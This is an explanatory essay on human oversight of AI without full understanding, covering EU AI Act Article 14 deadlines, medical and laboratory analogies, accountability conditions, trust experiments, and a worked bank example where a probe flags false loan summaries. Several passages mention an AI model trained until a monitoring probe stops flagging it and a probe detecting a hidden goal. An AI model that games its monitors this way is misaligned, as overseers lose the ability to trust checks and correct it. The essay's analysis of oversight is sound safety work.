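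None of this is binding yet. Article 14 was due to apply to the uses listed above from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing it, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days earlier. Article 14 will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Courts therefore haven't had to decide how much understanding is enough. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 14, which may settle some of this.

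### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors already rely on many treatments that nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium steadies people's moods. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which takes the opposite view, calls this the best objection to its position. London added that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from breast cancer patients because of a theory about how the cancer returns, until trials showed that the theory was false.

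*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about AI in general. Many explanations of a neural network come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, the network would no longer be a mystery and nobody would need the explanation. So the imitation must be wrong somewhere, or at least nobody knows whether it is faithful. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. People could then rely on the system because it performs consistently, whether or not they understood how it works.

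*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. But *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that clinicians who use models with prominent explanations seem to become worse at catching the models' major errors.

Verifying outputs works only where experts can tell a right output from a wrong one. They often can in medicine, because they eventually see whether the patient recovers. Overseers of AI often can't judge the output or can't safely wait for the outcome.

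A second difficulty is that a drug trial predicts results elsewhere only if the important conditions stay the same. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on both sides of the debate and found no consensus. One critic it quotes notes that an AI model may do badly even in another hospital in the same city. A model for detecting eye disease in diabetics had beaten expert ophthalmologists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the pictures unusable.

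Blackman and Veerapen reply that explaining each output wouldn't have solved this. A doctor can compare a patient with the people in the model's training data, just as they would with the people in a drug trial. This seems right, but the doctor still has to know a lot. Someone must have recorded what the training data contained, and the doctor must have some idea which differences matter. Age obviously might matter, but few people would have thought of the lighting.

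The comparison with drugs is weakest when the system can adapt. Aspirin doesn't change in response to a trial, but an AI model changes whenever developers train it, and training against a probe can teach it to pass the check without behaving any better. The nearest medical case is antibiotics, where the drug stays the same but the bacteria evolve. Long after the original trial, laboratories keep testing whether an antibiotic still kills the bacteria that patients have now. They don't need a complete theory of the drug to do this.

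Laboratory machines are a better model for some checks than drugs are. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, note that a laboratory tests a blood analyzer against reference samples and then doesn't recheck it at every use. This is reasonable because the analyzer's task is fixed and the reference samples represent it. A proof checker's task is also fixed, because the rules are the same for every theorem. An AI agent gets a different task each time, and Lotz and Wenzel say it's an open question how to validate one. They suggest validating the tools it uses, such as a program that analyzes images, but people would still have to review which tools the agent chose and what it gave them.

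### Who answers for the decision

When lithium harms a patient, a doctor is accountable for the choice of drug, the dose and the monitoring, even though no doctor can explain how lithium works. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, describes what is missing when software makes such decisions. People can question a colleague who approves a change, and can punish one who was careless. When an AI agent approves a change, nobody is responsible unless the organization has made someone responsible. Colleagues also tend to admit when they don't know enough to judge, whereas AI systems write in much the same confident tone whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

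A person can be responsible for relying on a check, even if they can't check the result themselves. According to Lotz and Wenzel, only people who are able to check a result can bear responsibility for it. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could take responsibility for using the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody can check the 17 million lines of its proof. But an engineer who uses the theorem can be expected to know that several kernels accepted the proof and that specialists had reviewed the statement. If the engineer had relied on a single compilation by a stranger, people could fairly blame them.

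Dykstra gives six conditions for being accountable without full understanding. The organization must state the scope and assumptions of what it knows, have evidence that others can inspect, and make particular people responsible. It must also list what remains unknown, make sure that someone can act on the information, and keep all of this up to date as the system changes. A probe could meet these conditions even if no one can interpret its weights. Its test results would be the evidence, and the unknowns would include every kind of case it had not been tested on.

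Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that AI systems should put the reasoning patterns they rely on into written records, with evidence and a stated scope, which people could inspect and then endorse or reject. A senior programmer could see the rule behind an AI's advice on a program's design and recognize it as outdated. Later users would see who had approved which rule. These records would be useful when people can judge the advice on its merits, as they can with a design rule. But the records wouldn't show that the AI had used the rule, and Liu and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models' written reasoning often doesn't reflect how they decide.

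### How people respond to proofs and explanations

An overseer's response to a check depends partly on how its verdict is presented, and two experiments suggest that people are easily impressed by the wrong things. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people online to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and that an online bank had offered to invest as much of it as they liked. Some participants had a human adviser with a professional certificate. The others had FinBot, an AI system, and were told either nothing about its quality, that a well-known German testing agency had certified it, or that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly.

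| Adviser | Participants | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | 129 | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 130 | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, proved | 133 | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

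The proof didn't measurably increase trust. The study tested whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", in the words of its title, and found no statistically significant difference in investments between the three versions of FinBot (p = 0.54). The median in the third row looks higher, but the amounts people chose varied enormously within every group, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

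People who heard about the proof felt they understood FinBot better than people who heard nothing, and this was the only clear difference between the groups. Yet they had learned very little about how it worked. Tausch and colleagues mention that a proof could guarantee that a cautious customer always gets a low-risk portfolio, but such a portfolio can still lose money. An overseer who feels better informed because a system is "formally verified", but doesn't know what the proof covers, is worse off than one who knows they are ignorant.

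Participants then learned how their investment had performed over five imaginary years. Those whose adviser had made 10% a year rated its dependability 4.91 out of 7, while those whose adviser had lost 3% a year rated it 3.42. Participants had been told that the market was partly responsible. A single good or bad result affected their opinions far more than a certificate or a proof did, though it is poor evidence of an adviser's quality. But the money was imaginary, and the study explained formal verification only briefly. People with real savings at stake might have read more carefully.

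*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had more reason to pay attention, in quiz tournaments where 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a team first gave its own answer, then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before settling on a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

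The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always picking the correct AI agent whenever either was correct would have scored 77.6%. But the signals that persuaded the teams were often poor. When one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. Teams rarely chose an answer because of confidence scores, but when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

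The AI's explanations posed a similar problem. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether the players chose it. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accurate) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%), both as rated by a language model. The players' choices more closely tracked surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) or resembled the question in meaning (66%). Only one feature, whether the explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question, was among the top six predictors for both.

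Agreement also persuaded teams, even when it was misleading. Teams rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, but they did so more than 10% of the time when both agents gave the same wrong answer. When a team was wrong and one agent agreed with it, the team ignored the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. An overseer who sees two checks agree should ask whether both could be making the same mistake.

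In another part of the game, the AI agents could answer without asking, and a wrong answer lost the team points. As a kind of stop button, teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. Compared with an ideal player who knew in advance what each agent would do, teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. Nobody could match that ideal, but the pattern suggests that people tend to let a failing system run too long.

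The players improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later. They could learn because they could see their score. The overseer of a system that might fail once in ten years gets no such practice, so somebody would have to provide it through drills and planted errors.

### Responding to an alarm

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to summarize loan applications, and its staff decide on the loans mostly by reading the summaries. A probe scores each summary for false statements. On a normal day it flags about 10 of 1,000 summaries, nearly all of them false alarms. One morning it flags 40 of the first 1,000. The person in charge cannot read the probe, but needs to know four things:

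| What the overseer needs to know | In this case |
|---|---|
| What the check certifies | Developers tested the probe on summaries of ordinary personal loans, for statements that contradict the application |
| How often it is wrong | It flags 1% of accurate summaries and misses 40% of false ones |
| What else could cause the alarm | A new kind of application, an updated model or a software fault |
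| What stopping costs | €20,000 a day, because staff must read every application themselves |

The first row limits what overseers can conclude from the alarm. Nobody built the probe to detect whether the bank is treating some applicants unfairly, so the alarm isn't evidence that it is.

If accurate summaries set off the probe independently 1% of the time, 1,000 of them would almost never produce 40 flags. Overseers who see 40 can therefore infer from the error rate that something has changed, but they can't tell from it what changed.

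The overseer can narrow down the cause without understanding the probe. Suppose the bank has kept 200 old summaries, half of which are known to contain false statements, and runs them through the model and the probe again. If the scores have changed, someone has changed the model or the software. If the scores are the same, the cause is probably in the new applications. The overseer checks those and finds that 30 of the 40 flagged applications used a new form for self-employed people.

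Either the agent is misreading the new form, or the probe is raising false alarms because it wasn't trained on anything like it. To find out, somebody has to compare summaries with applications. Checking 12 summaries at ten minutes each takes two hours.

Meanwhile the overseer must decide whether to stop the agent. Suppose that a day of false summaries would do €200,000 of damage through bad loans and unfair refusals. Stopping the agent costs €20,000, which is 10% of that, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the summaries are false is more than 10%. The overseer doesn't need an exact probability. Both explanations seem plausible, so the chance is clearly above 10% and the agent should stop while someone reads.

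If all 12 summaries turn out to be false, the bank also needs to know what share of false summaries the probe misses. The probe catches 60% of them, so 30 correct flags suggest that there are about 50 false summaries, 20 of which it missed. Holding back only the flagged summaries would let those 20 through. Even that estimate is a guess, because nobody has measured how many false summaries the probe misses on the new form. It would be safer for staff to reread every application that used the new form.

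The bank would also have legal duties once the rules apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer with reason to think that a system may present a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. One flag would hardly be such a reason when ten harmless ones arrive every day, but 12 false summaries out of 12 probably would. The bank must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A log that shows only a score of 0.83 won't help an investigator much, so the bank should also record the threshold and which versions of the model and the probe were running.

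The overseer never needs to know what any of the probe's weights represent, how training produced them, or how the model turns an application into a summary. The provider may need to know some of this to repair the agent.

The response was fairly easy because someone could compare the summaries with the applications. If a probe indicated that a model had a hidden goal, there would be no document to check the finding against. The overseer would still know the probe's error rates and what would be lost by stopping, and could look for other causes of the alarm. If the possible harm were large and permanent, it could be right to stop on quite weak evidence and accept that most such alarms would be false.

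Before restarting the agent, the overseer has to find out how the provider changed it. A new version that no longer sets off the probe is a good sign if the provider corrected the way the agent reads the form. But if the provider trained the agent until the probe stopped flagging it, the summaries may be as false as before, and the bank should read another sample before it trusts either the agent or the probe.
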